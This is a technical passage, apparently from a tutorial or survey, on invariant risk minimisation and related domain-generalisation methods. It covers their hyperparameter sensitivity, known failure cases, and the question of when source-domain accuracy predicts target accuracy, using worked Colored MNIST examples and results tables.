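For a predictor $\Phi = aX_1 + bX_2$ in the same example, the derivative of the squared error is

$$2\left[\sigma^2\left(a^2 + 2ab + 2b^2 - a - 2b\right) + b^2\right]$$

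The pooled ERM predictor has $a = 0.0625$ and $b = 0.9375$. Its derivative is 0.59 in the domain with $\sigma^2 = 10$ and −0.59 in the domain with $\sigma^2 = 20$, so its outputs are slightly too large in the first and too small in the second. The penalty is 0.34 in each domain. The predictor that uses only the cause has zero penalty in both domains but a much higher source risk, so $\lambda$ determines which of the two predictors has the lower penalised objective.

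The table shows the weights that minimise the IRMv1 objective. In the target domain, $\sigma^2$ is 10 and the effect has the opposite sign, $X_2 \leftarrow -Y + N_2$.

| $\lambda$ | Weights on $(X_1, X_2)$ | Average source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | (0.06, 0.94) | 0.94 | 73.6 |
| 10 | (0.36, 0.77) | 1.6 | 51.8 |
| 100 | (0.74, 0.46) | 5.2 | 26.6 |
| 1,000 | (0.92, 0.23) | 9.2 | 16.3 |
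| 1,000,000 | (1.00, 0.03) | 14.2 | 10.5 |
| No limit | (1, 0) | 15 | 10 |

Source error rises at every step while target error falls. The weight on the effect also declines slowly, falling only to a ninth of its value when $\lambda$ rises from 1,000 to a million.

With real data, training estimates the derivative from small batches of examples. Squaring a noisy estimate adds its variance to the penalty, on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the estimates from two separate batches, which gives the correct squared derivative on average.

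### Objectives based on other invariances

Several other methods add a different penalty to the average risk, or replace the average.

- Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in risk between domains: $\sum_e R^e + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}(R^1, \dots, R^m)$.
- CORAL penalises differences between the covariance matrices $C^e$ of the features: $\sum_e R^e + \lambda \sum_{e \neq e'} \|C^e - C^{e'}\|^2$.
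- Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier $d$ that tries to identify the domain from the features, and trains the representation to make $d$ fail: $\min_{\phi, w} \max_d \sum_e \left[R^e(w \circ \phi) - \lambda L^e(d \circ \phi)\right]$, where $L^e$ is the loss of $d$.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest source risk: $\min_f \max_e R^e(f)$.

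These objectives treat the two running examples differently.

| Method | What it tries to equalise | Colour in Colored MNIST | The cause $X_1$ in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | The best rescaling of the output | Penalised | Not penalised |
| REx | The risk | Penalised | Penalised, because the risks are 10 and 20 |
| CORAL, domain-adversarial training | The feature distribution | Not penalised if the labels are balanced | Penalised, because the variances are 10 and 20 |
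| Group DRO | Nothing | Preferred to shape | Rejected in favour of the effect |

REx has a second form that shows how it goes beyond group DRO. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) explain in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that risk is linear in the data distribution, so a weighted sum of source risks is the risk in a mixture of the source domains. If some weights may be negative, as long as they all add up to 1, the sum can also represent domains outside the range of those mixtures. In Colored MNIST, group DRO selects colour over shape because colour's largest source error is lower, at 20% compared with 25%. With weights of 2 and −1 on its source error rates of 20% and 10%, colour scores 30%, which is its error in a hypothetical domain where colour disagrees with the label 30% of the time. Shape still scores 25%, so it is selected instead. The user has to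 decide how negative the weights may be, and here they would have to go below −0.5 for shape to be selected.

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, a solution of the group DRO problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the source risks, so group DRO amounts to ERM with different domain weights. Reweighting is useful if one source domain is rare or difficult, but it cannot remove the effect in the worked example, whatever the weights.

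The usual argument for feature matching is an upper bound on the target error, equal to the sum of the source error, the distance between the feature distributions, and the error of the best single classifier for both domains. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that users often treat the last term as a constant, although it depends on the representation. Matching the features can increase it.

### How the first results depended on the settings

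In the original Colored MNIST experiment, IRMv1 averaged 66.9% target accuracy over ten runs (standard deviation 2.5 points), and ERM averaged 17.1% (standard deviation 0.6 points). The IRMv1 network was not perfectly invariant, because the probability of label 1 differed between domains for its most extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues attribute this to the small number of such examples.

The paper does not report $\lambda$ or the training schedule for this experiment. In the paper's simulations with artificial variables, Arjovsky and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using one of the three source domains. For *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) worked from the original Colored MNIST code. They report that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the ERM settings arbitrarily, but drew IRMv1's settings at random and kept the network with the highest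 minimum accuracy over the source and target domains. Only IRMv1 therefore benefited from oracle selection.

Kamath and colleagues also list the ranges:

| Setting | Range or value |
|---|---|
| Penalty weight $\lambda$ after warm-up | 100 to 1,000,000, uniform on a logarithmic scale |
| Warm-up, with a penalty weight of 1 | 50 to 250 steps |
| Total training | 501 steps, each on the full data |
| Units per hidden layer | 64 to 511 |
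| Learning rate | about 0.0003 to 0.003 |
| Penalty on large network weights | 0.00001 to 0.01 |

The 66.9% therefore shows that some settings in these ranges let IRMv1 learn mostly shape, but a user without target labels cannot tell from it what accuracy to expect.

To make the comparison fairer, Kamath and colleagues trained 100 networks per method with squared error and random settings from these ranges. IRMv1 had a much lower target loss than ERM across these runs, so its advantage on this problem did not depend entirely on oracle selection. But when they chose the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the source domains, with $\lambda$ set to a million for the comparison, it had a clearly higher target loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

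### A predictor that passes the test without being invariant

IRMv1 only tests whether rescaling a predictor's outputs would improve it. The original constraint is much stricter because it tests whether any function of the features would do better. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a predictor could satisfy IRMv1 but violate the original constraint. Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor in a simplified version of Colored MNIST.

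Each image has only two features, shape $x_1$ and colour $x_2$, and both they and the label take the values −1 and 1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain. Colour disagrees 20% of the time in the first source domain and 25% in the second. For a predictor $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and squared error, the penalty is zero in domain $e$ when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\, a\, b^e = w_1 a + w_2 b^e$$

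Here $a = 0.8$ is the correlation between shape and label, and $b^e$ is the correlation between colour and label, which is 0.6 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second. Subtracting one domain's equation from the other's gives $2 w_1 w_2 a = w_2$, so either $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/(2a) = 0.625$. The first case gives the shape predictor $0.8x_1$ or a predictor that always outputs zero. In the second case, $w_2$ is 0.33 or −0.33.

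| Predictor | Weights on (shape, colour) | Loss, source 1 | Loss, source 2 | Loss when colour disagrees 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | (0.69, 0.25) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM | (0.8, 0) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1, $\lambda \to \infty$ | (0.625, 0.33) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The loss is half the squared error. Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 for ERM in the last column, but their predictor works out at 0.30.)

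The shape predictor and the mixed predictor both have zero penalty, but the mixed predictor has lower source risk, so its IRMv1 objective is lower. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the weight on colour grows from 0.25 to 0.33, and the target loss rises above ERM's.

The mixed predictor is not invariant. Among images whose shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1, the average label is 0.38 in the first domain and 0.50 in the second, while the predictor outputs 0.29 in both. These outputs are too small, but its outputs for images where shape and colour agree are slightly too large, and the two errors cancel in the derivative.

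More source domains would not help if colour disagreed with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them. But the mixed solution exists only when shape disagrees with the label less than about 15% of the time, or more than about 85%. In the original Colored MNIST this rate is 25%, so the problem does not arise. With cross-entropy, the mixed solution appears only when the rate is below about 8%. All three predictors in the table follow shape whenever the two features conflict, so they differ in confidence but not in accuracy.

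The failure was milder with neural networks. On a Colored MNIST version of this problem, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same target loss. IRMv1 did visibly worse than ERM when Kamath and colleagues made colour the stable feature and used a network that processes colour and digit separately.

They also show that full IRM can choose badly among predictors that really are invariant. In their example, two features each predict the label in the same way in every domain, but one is uninformative more often in some domains than in others. If that feature is usually informative in the source domains, IRM selects it. The resulting predictor is no better than always predicting zero in the worst unseen domain, so the other feature would have been safer.

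### Reaching a zero penalty by memorising or recognising the domain

A large network can bring the penalty close to zero without learning stable features. Yoshida and Slavakis prove that if a predictor's total source risk is at most $\delta$, then its squared derivative in each source domain is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ measures how fast the derivative changes with the multiplier. If labels and outputs are close to −1 or 1 and the loss is squared error, $L$ is about 2, so a total risk of 0.01 limits the penalty to about 0.04. A network that has memorised the label of every training image has a low source risk and therefore a small penalty, whatever features it uses to recognise the images.

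In the Colored MNIST experiment with ResNet-18, a standard image network with millions of parameters, IRMv1's penalty on the source data was near zero over the last 50 training passes. But IRMv1 was less accurate on the target data than modified versions whose penalty stayed higher, so choosing the model with the smallest penalty would have meant choosing a less accurate one.

A network that can recognise the domain can bring the IRMv1 penalty to zero without memorisation. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, note that IRM guarantees a shared optimal classifier only for feature values that occur in more than one domain. For example, a network trained on the chest X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH could output a pneumonia probability of 34.2% for every Mount Sinai film and 1.2% for every NIH film. Its average output would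 equal the pneumonia rate at each hospital, so rescaling the output would not lower the loss at either, and the penalty would be exactly zero. This shortcut inflated the pooled score of Zech and colleagues, and no value of $\lambda$ would remove it. Reweighting the source data so that pneumonia is equally common at both hospitals removes the incentive to learn the shortcut.

### Variants of IRM and richer starting features

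Yoshida and Slavakis summarise several proposed ways around these problems. Bayesian IRM replaces the single classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers given the data, and encourages this distribution to agree across domains. This is meant to reduce overfitting, because a classifier fitted to few examples in one domain is uncertain and should count for less. Another proposal prunes the network so that it has less capacity to memorise. BLOC-IRM returns to the nested problem and simplifies its inner part instead of replacing that part with a single penalty.

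The game-based version gives each domain its own classifier and averages them for prediction. The goal of training is a Nash equilibrium, where no domain can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier. This avoids the derivative penalty and allows non-linear classifiers, which addresses the gap that Kamath and colleagues exploit. But finding an equilibrium is itself a difficult optimisation problem.

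Pareto IRM, the multi-objective version, treats the average risk, the IRMv1 penalty and the REx penalty as separate goals and looks for solutions where none can improve without another getting worse. There are usually many such solutions, so the user still has to decide how much source accuracy to give up.

Another option is to change the features from which invariance training starts. The penalty discourages unstable features but does little to help a network discover stable ones. If early training has produced a network that detects only colour, a strong penalty may leave it with no useful features. If the network started with features that described both shape and colour, which could come from pretraining on other images, invariance training would only have to choose between them. This approach cannot help if the stable feature is missing from the starting set, and pretrained features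 can also contain plenty of unwanted information, as in the pathology networks that identified medical centres.

### Two methods from 2025

Yoshida and Slavakis apply the idea behind REx to the IRMv1 penalty. That penalty squares an average derivative, so it is not linear in the data distribution and a weighted sum cannot extrapolate it. They therefore square each example's derivative before averaging. One version, v-IRMv1, also penalises the variance of this average across domains. The other, mm-IRMv1, uses the weighted sum across domains that makes the penalty largest, with negative weights allowed.

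Squaring each example's derivative adds label noise to the penalty, so a large value does not always mean that a predictor is far from invariant. The two-batch estimate of Arjovsky and colleagues avoids adding this noise. In the worked example, the new quantity is 400 and 1,600 in the two source domains for the predictor that uses only the cause, compared with about 73 and 148 for the pooled ERM predictor.

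They report these target accuracies with ResNet-18:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| v-IRMv1 | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |
| Bayesian IRM | 66.5% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 56.7% |
| BLOC-IRM | 67.2% | 67.3% | 71.3% | 51.2% |

v-IRMv1 beats ERM by an average of 21 points over the four datasets. The entire gain comes from the two coloured datasets, where the researchers added a spurious feature and reversed it in the target. On PACS and VLCS, which contain ordinary images from different styles or collections, ERM averages 67.2% and v-IRMv1 67.15%. Broader comparisons by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found little advantage over well-tuned ERM.

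The same researchers tested the methods on increasingly similar source domains, using artificial data with five causes and five effects. They measured the average squared error in the weights on the causes, which should all be 1. As the source domains became more alike, this error rose from 0.49 to 1.42 for IRMv1 and from 0.22 to 1.01 for mm-IRMv1. A predictor with all weights at zero would have an error of 1, so neither method recovered the causes in the hardest setting. On images, v-IRMv1 was the more reliable of the two new versions. Yoshida and Slavakis explain that the domain with the largest penalty can change abruptly during training, which makes mm-IRMv1 unstable in large networks.

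*Moment Alignment* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the shape of the loss around the final classifier in each domain. Its method, CMA, matches both the gradient (slope) and the Hessian (curvature) across domains. In the paper's framework, IRM matches gradients, CORAL and a method called Fishr match Hessians, and a few earlier methods match both with more computation. CMA is faster because it computes both with exact formulas.

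If one classifier is optimal in every source domain, their theory bounds the extra loss from moving to the target by a term proportional to the largest difference between the domains' Hessians. For squared error, the Hessian with respect to a linear classifier's weights is $2\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$, so matching Hessians means matching the second moments of the features, much as CORAL does. CMA therefore also penalises the cause in the worked example, because its Hessians, 20 and 40, differ.

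The guarantee assumes that the target is a mixture of the source domains. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption mild because mixtures of enough normal distributions can approximate almost any smooth distribution, but a user has a fixed and usually small number of source domains. For example, the Colored MNIST target, where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, is not a mixture of domains where it disagrees 10% and 20% of the time. When a target is a mixture of the source domains, its risk is a weighted average of the source risks and cannot exceed the largest, so group DRO already offers protection.

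Chen and colleagues claim that CMA matches the best existing methods on standard benchmarks and is more accurate than ERM and Fishr on the worst-performing group of examples. The claimed improvement over ERM is more modest than the large gains on coloured digits.

### The settings and their effects

An invariance method adds at least three settings to the usual ones.

**Penalty weight.** If $\lambda$ is too large, sampling noise becomes a problem, because even a stable feature's relation to the label differs slightly between two finite samples. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three source domains where shape disagrees with the label exactly 25% of the time, then change the rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes for colour. When $\lambda$ is small, the original and altered domains give nearly the same solution. Above some threshold, the solution for the altered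 domains abruptly becomes the predictor that always outputs zero. More data raises this threshold.

A value of $\lambda$ that works on one problem may be useless on another, even if only the units differ. Predicting house prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies the squared error by a million and the IRMv1 penalty by a trillion, so keeping the same trade-off requires a $\lambda$ a million times smaller.

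**Warm-up length.** A predictor that always outputs zero has no IRMv1 penalty, so a strong penalty from the first step can trap training there. In the worked example, suppose the predictor is $aX_1$ and $\lambda = 1$. The objective is

$$30(1-a)^2 + 30 + 2000\,a^2(1-a)^2$$

Gradient descent with small steps reaches the correct weight of 1 if it starts between 0.49 and 1, but ends at about 0.015 if it starts between 0 and 0.48. A warm-up with little or no penalty first brings the weight close to 1. But a long warm-up gives a large network time to memorise the source data, after which the penalty has little left to correct.

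*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization* is an independent version of the code whose developer asks readers for settings that make training stable. The developer considers it important to begin with something close to ERM, and says the original code starts with a penalty weight of 0, whereas Kamath and colleagues give 1. The difference is probably minor compared with the later weight of 100 or more.

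If training stops soon after the warm-up, the penalty has little time to affect the network. If training continues too long, the network may bring the penalty to zero by memorising the training examples. In Colored MNIST this is easy to notice, because source accuracy then exceeds the 85% achievable from colour. In most real datasets nobody knows the corresponding limit. The runs of Kamath and colleagues all lasted 501 steps and varied the other settings together, so they do not show how much the stopping point matters on its own.

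Some methods need more settings, such as the lowest weight allowed in REx or the variance weight in v-IRMv1. The settings also interact, since a higher learning rate shortens the warm-up a network needs and a larger network memorises sooner. Five penalty weights, three warm-up lengths and three stopping points give 45 candidate models for a single network size and learning rate.

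## Why source accuracy cannot settle the choice, and when it is still a good guide

The simplest way to choose among 45 candidate models is pooled source validation, which means measuring each model's accuracy on held-out source data and keeping the most accurate one. This works well for some targets and very badly for others, and the user cannot tell from the source data alone which kind of target they have.

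### Two targets that fit the same source data

Suppose the pool contains only the colour classifier and the shape classifier from Colored MNIST. In world A, the correlation between colour and label is reversed in the target, as in the original dataset. In world B, the correlation between shape and label is reversed instead, so shape agrees with the label only 25% of the time, while colour agrees 85% of the time. The source data are identical in both worlds.

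| Choice | Source accuracy | Target accuracy, world A | Target accuracy, world B | Regret, world A | Regret, world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 85% | 10% | 85% | 65 points | 0 |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0 | 60 points |

A rule that uses only source data gets the same input in both worlds, so it must choose in the same way in both. This is true of pooled validation, leave-one-domain-out validation, a comparison of IRM penalties and any combination of these. More source images would not help, because they would look the same in both worlds.

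A rule can limit its regret by choosing at random. If it picks colour with probability $q$, its expected regret is $65q$ points in world A and $60(1-q)$ points in world B. Raising $q$ increases one and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

$$65q = 60(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{60}{125} = 0.48$$

The expected regret is then about 31 points in either world, and no other rule for choosing between these two classifiers has a lower worst-case expected regret. The highest expected accuracy that a rule can guarantee is only 49%, which comes from picking colour with probability 0.4 and is the same in both worlds. If the two labels are equally common, tossing a coin for each label would do slightly better.

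### How an assumption makes the source data useful

The argument shows that a selection rule needs an assumption about the target. Source data can still be strong evidence once the user has made one.

If the user assumes that any relation that is the same in every source domain also holds in the target, world B is impossible, because shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both source domains. World A is still possible, because colour's agreement with the label varies, from 80% in one source domain to 90% in the other. The source data now favour shape, but pooled validation misses this because it averages away the difference between the domains.

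The same assumption would not help in Ye and colleagues' example where colour predicts the label perfectly in every source domain, because colour looks as stable as shape.

Different assumptions about the target lead to different choices. If the target is a mixture of the two source domains, colour disagrees with the label between 10% and 20% of the time, and the colour classifier is 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the shape classifier. In that case, pooled validation correctly selects the colour classifier.

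*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a method that makes such assumptions an explicit input. The user draws a causal diagram marking what may differ between domains, and the method searches for the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk across the target domains that fit both the diagram and the source data. On Colored MNIST, the method generates data in which colour and label have opposite correlations, then trains a classifier to do well on both. A different diagram could lead to a different classifier from the same source data.

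The user doesn't have to be certain about the assumption. If worlds A and B are the only possibilities, shape has the higher expected accuracy whenever the probability of world A is above 48%.

### Why pooled validation favours a weak penalty

Pooled validation conflicts directly with the purpose of an invariance penalty. Let $R_\lambda$ be the source risk and $P_\lambda$ the penalty of the model that minimises $R + \lambda P$. Compare this model with the one for a larger weight $\lambda'$. Each minimises its own objective, so

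$$R_\lambda + \lambda P_\lambda \le R_{\lambda'} + \lambda P_{\lambda'} \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_{\lambda'} + \lambda' P_{\lambda'} \le R_\lambda + \lambda' P_\lambda$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda' - \lambda)(P_{\lambda'} - P_\lambda) \le 0$, so the larger weight cannot increase the penalty. The first inequality then gives $R_\lambda \le R_{\lambda'}$. A stronger penalty therefore never lowers the source risk and usually raises it. Validation loss estimates this risk, so a rule that minimises validation loss will choose $\lambda = 0$ or a value too small to have much effect.

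In Colored MNIST, raising $\lambda$ makes the model rely on shape instead of colour, and its source accuracy falls from 85% to 75%. In the earlier example with one cause and one effect, selecting $\lambda$ by validation would give $\lambda = 0$, which has the lowest source error but the highest target error.

In world A, a larger validation set makes the rule more likely to select the wrong classifier. With 100 validation images, the shape classifier would look better than the colour classifier by chance about 4% of the time. With 1,000 images, this would almost never happen.

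The inequality assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In practice a mild penalty can reduce overfitting, and pooled validation may then select a $\lambda$ above zero. But it selects that value because the penalty improves predictions on the source domains, whether or not it also helps in a different target.

In Ye and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, models with higher validation accuracy had lower target accuracy. They argue that this also explains why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no method clearly better than ERM. A rule based on source accuracy tends to choose the models that behave most like ERM, whichever method produced them.

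This explanation fits the results of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz on Colored MNIST. Averaged over the choice of target domain, IRM had 51.8% accuracy with pooled validation and 70.2% with oracle selection, so the settings they tried included much better ones than pooled validation selected. The explanation does not fit their other six datasets. IRM was on average 1.8 points less accurate than ERM on those datasets even with oracle selection, so a better selection rule could not have made IRM the better method there, at least among the settings they tried.

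### Accuracy on the line

The two-worlds argument shows what could happen, but not how often it does. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked at many actual shifts and found that source accuracy often predicts target accuracy very well. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each shift, they tested the models on new data from the training distribution and from a second distribution, then plotted the two accuracies against each other.

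Source and target accuracy are both on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy to the matching number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. For many shifts, the points then lie close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in target performance that the line accounts for.

| Training data | Target | $R^2$ |
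|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | CIFAR-10.2, new photographs collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another collection | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | ImageNet-V2, new photographs collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| FMoW-WILDS, satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
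| iWildCam-WILDS, animal photographs from automatic cameras | Other cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| iWildCam-WILDS | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

The line differs from the diagonal because models usually lose accuracy on the target, but the drop is predictable and the ranking of models stays mostly the same. Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. For CIFAR-10.2, $R^2$ was 0.99 in each of these comparisons.

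Miller and colleagues conclude that if the relation holds for the shifts a user expects, the user can choose the best model for those shifts by choosing the best model on the source distribution. They also say that not all shifts have a linear trend.

Source accuracy can fail to rank close candidates correctly even when $R^2$ is high over a wide range of models. The typical distance from the line is $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$ times the spread of target performance in the pool. For FMoW-WILDS, that is about 13% of the spread, so if target accuracies had a standard deviation of ten points, the line's predictions would typically be off by a little over one point. Two candidates half a point apart on source data could easily be in the opposite order on the target, although choosing the worse one would then lose little target accuracy.

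### Where the line comes from

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the input $x$ has $d$ features with mean $y\mu$ and independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. In the target, $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$ and $\sigma$ becomes $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a random unit vector.

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its source accuracy on the probit scale is $\theta^\top\mu / (\sigma\|\theta\|)$. Replacing the mean and the noise with their target values gives

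$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{target}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\, \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{source}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma} \cdot \frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation. The first term on the right is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second depends on how far the random direction $\Delta$ points along the classifier's weights. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$. With a slope of 0.7, source accuracies of 90% and 95% become about 82% and 88% in the target.

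The derivation requires $\Delta$ to be independent of the classifiers. This fails when the target reverses a spurious feature's correlation with the label, because the shift then points against the weights of every classifier that relies on the source correlation.

Suppose we have a stable feature, a spurious feature and an irrelevant feature, each with noise variance 1. When the label is 1, their means are 1, 2 and 0 respectively. The means change sign when the label is −1. In the target domain, the spurious feature's means have the opposite signs.

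| Weights on (stable, spurious, irrelevant) | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.25, 2) | 75% | 59% |
| (1, 0.25, 1) | 85% | 64% |
| (1, 0.25, 0) | 93% | 69% |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 96% | 50% |
| (1, 2, 0) | 99% | 9% |
| (1, 0, 0) | 84% | 84% |

The first three classifiers differ only in how much weight they put on the irrelevant feature. Source accuracy ranks them correctly for the target, even though all three use the spurious feature, whose relationship to the label is reversed there. Among classifiers that ignore the irrelevant feature, putting more weight on the spurious feature raises source accuracy and lowers target accuracy, until the weight reaches the value that maximises source accuracy.

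So how useful source accuracy is depends on the pool of candidates as well as the target. Training longer or on more data will often produce candidates that differ like the first three, while changing $\lambda$ is meant to produce candidates that differ in how much they use unstable features. A user could therefore reasonably choose the learning rate by source accuracy but want to choose $\lambda$ another way.

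Miller and colleagues mainly studied models trained without an invariance penalty, and their formal conjecture covers only ERM. But they cite earlier work in which several methods intended to make models more robust, including distributionally robust optimisation, failed to beat ERM on FMoW-WILDS and two variants of ImageNet.

### Shifts without a clear line

The most worrying exception in their study is Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. The task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital absent from the training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue. Among models with 95% source accuracy, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%. A user who chose one of these models by source accuracy could therefore see accuracy fall by about 45 points at the new hospital.

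The variation remained after Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the variation a lot but did not remove it. One possible cause is that images from the same slide or hospital resemble each other, so the test set contains less independent information than its size suggests. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, near-duplicate test images increased the variation much more than near-duplicate training images did.

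Random noise is another exception. Miller and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.44 when they added noise of equal strength in every direction to the CIFAR-10 test images, but 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images.

For example, suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while another has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. A classifier using only the first feature has a source accuracy of 84%, and one using only the second has 98%. Adding noise with variance 1 to both features reduces these accuracies to 76% and 58%, so the ranking reverses. If the noise instead doubles each feature's variance, the accuracies are 76% and 92%, and the ranking stays the same.

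Pretraining can also change the line that relates source accuracy to target accuracy. Miller and colleagues pretrained models on ImageNet and then trained them further on the source data. On CIFAR-10.2 and FMoW-WILDS, these models followed the same line as models trained from scratch, but on iWildCam-WILDS they followed a different one. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without further training had their own line, on which accuracy fell less from source to target. When a pool mixes models from different lines, the one with the highest source accuracy may not have the highest target accuracy, even if source accuracy ranks the models on each line well.

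### When better source accuracy means worse target accuracy

Inverse relations also occur on real-world data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report several datasets on which improving source performance brings diminishing gains on the target and eventually losses. They point out that researchers who select models by source performance will miss the best models for the target, and so will never observe the inverse relation.

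This criticism limits what earlier positive findings can prove, because researchers who keep only the candidates with high source accuracy discard the models that could have revealed a conflict. But the criticism doesn't show that conflicts are common. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) summarises the work of Teney and colleagues as evidence that the positive relation holds on most datasets but not all.

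*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports a related result for detecting buses and trucks in images. Strengthening the correlation between colour and vehicle type in the training data from 0.75 to 0.9 raised accuracy for trucks by 4.2%, but a standard detection score for trucks fell by 21% on test images without this correlation. The experiment changed the training data rather than the choice among models, so it shows that a shortcut can improve one score and worsen another, but it does not test a selection rule.

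### How wrong labels can reverse the relation

Sanyal and colleagues find that the relation between source and target accuracy can turn from positive to negative when the training data contain wrong labels, the network memorises them, and there are irrelevant or spurious features. They fine-tuned about 400 networks on FMoW satellite images, selected so that 90% followed a fixed pairing between world region and label, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5.

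| Training data and networks | Relation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Region linked to label, correct labels, all memorised | Positive |
| Region linked to label, noisy labels, all memorised | Negative |
| Region linked to label, noisy labels, not all memorised | Positive, but weaker |
| No link between region and label, noisy labels | Almost none |

The networks that did not memorise all their labels were smaller, were more strongly regularised or had stopped training early. In this experiment, neither the noisy labels nor the spurious link alone made the relation between source and target accuracy negative. On Colored MNIST, the relation across networks of different widths was positive when label noise was low and negative when it was high.

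A feature that predicts the correct label cannot help a network memorise a wrong one, so the network has to use other details to identify the mislabelled example. Relying on these details does little harm on source data, where they vary at random and their effects mostly cancel. But if many of them shift against the network's weights in the target data, the small effects add up.

Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier that uses $n$ irrelevant features. The weights on these features have sizes between $\tau$ and $M$. The target shifts the features against the weights by a weighted average of $\gamma$, with independent noise of scale $\sigma$. If the classifier's score for an example is positive and at most $C$, and $C$ is less than $n\tau\gamma$, the shift makes the score zero or negative with probability at least

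$$1 - \exp\left(-\frac{n\,(\tau\gamma - C/n)^2}{2\sigma^2 M^2}\right)$$

Suppose every weight has size 0.1, the average shift is 0.25, the noise scale is 0.25 and $C$ is 1. With 50 irrelevant features, the shift lowers the score by 1.25 on average, and the formula gives a probability of at least 63%. With 100, the score falls by 2.5 on average and the probability is almost 1.

In simulations with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant ones and 20% wrong labels, larger training sets raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy. These simulations exaggerate the danger for ordinary use, because Sanyal and colleagues calculated the shift from each trained model's weights, so that every irrelevant feature moved in the direction that hurt that model. When they rotated the shift until it was nearly perpendicular to the weights, higher source accuracy again went with higher target accuracy, as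 the model of Miller and colleagues would predict. The satellite experiments don't have this problem, but few real datasets have as much label noise.

Label noise also matters in the original Colored MNIST, but for a different reason. It makes the stable feature, shape, less accurate than the spurious one, colour, even for a network that memorises nothing. If step 2 of the construction did not flip 25% of the labels, the shape classifier would be right every time, and pooled validation would choose it over the colour classifier.

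### Whether the line justifies source validation

The results of Miller and colleagues arguably support source validation, which would have chosen a good model on most of their shifts. One objection is that a benchmark where source and target accuracy fall on a line does not test for spurious features. If avoiding a spurious feature never improves target accuracy, the benchmark cannot show the value of methods designed to avoid it.

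Some evidence supports the objection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets in which the domain affects the relation between image and label. In the other six, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label is correct. This fits the oracle results above, where IRM had a large advantage on Colored MNIST and none on average across the other datasets.

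Newer results also show that other methods can do much better than ERM on datasets with known spurious features. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports gains over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds (bird photographs), 49.5% on CelebA (celebrity photographs) and 6.6% on Colored MNIST. Its method uses a small amount of unlabelled target data, so these gains do not show what a user could achieve with source data alone. Most of the other methods in the comparison did poorly, and some did worse than ERM.

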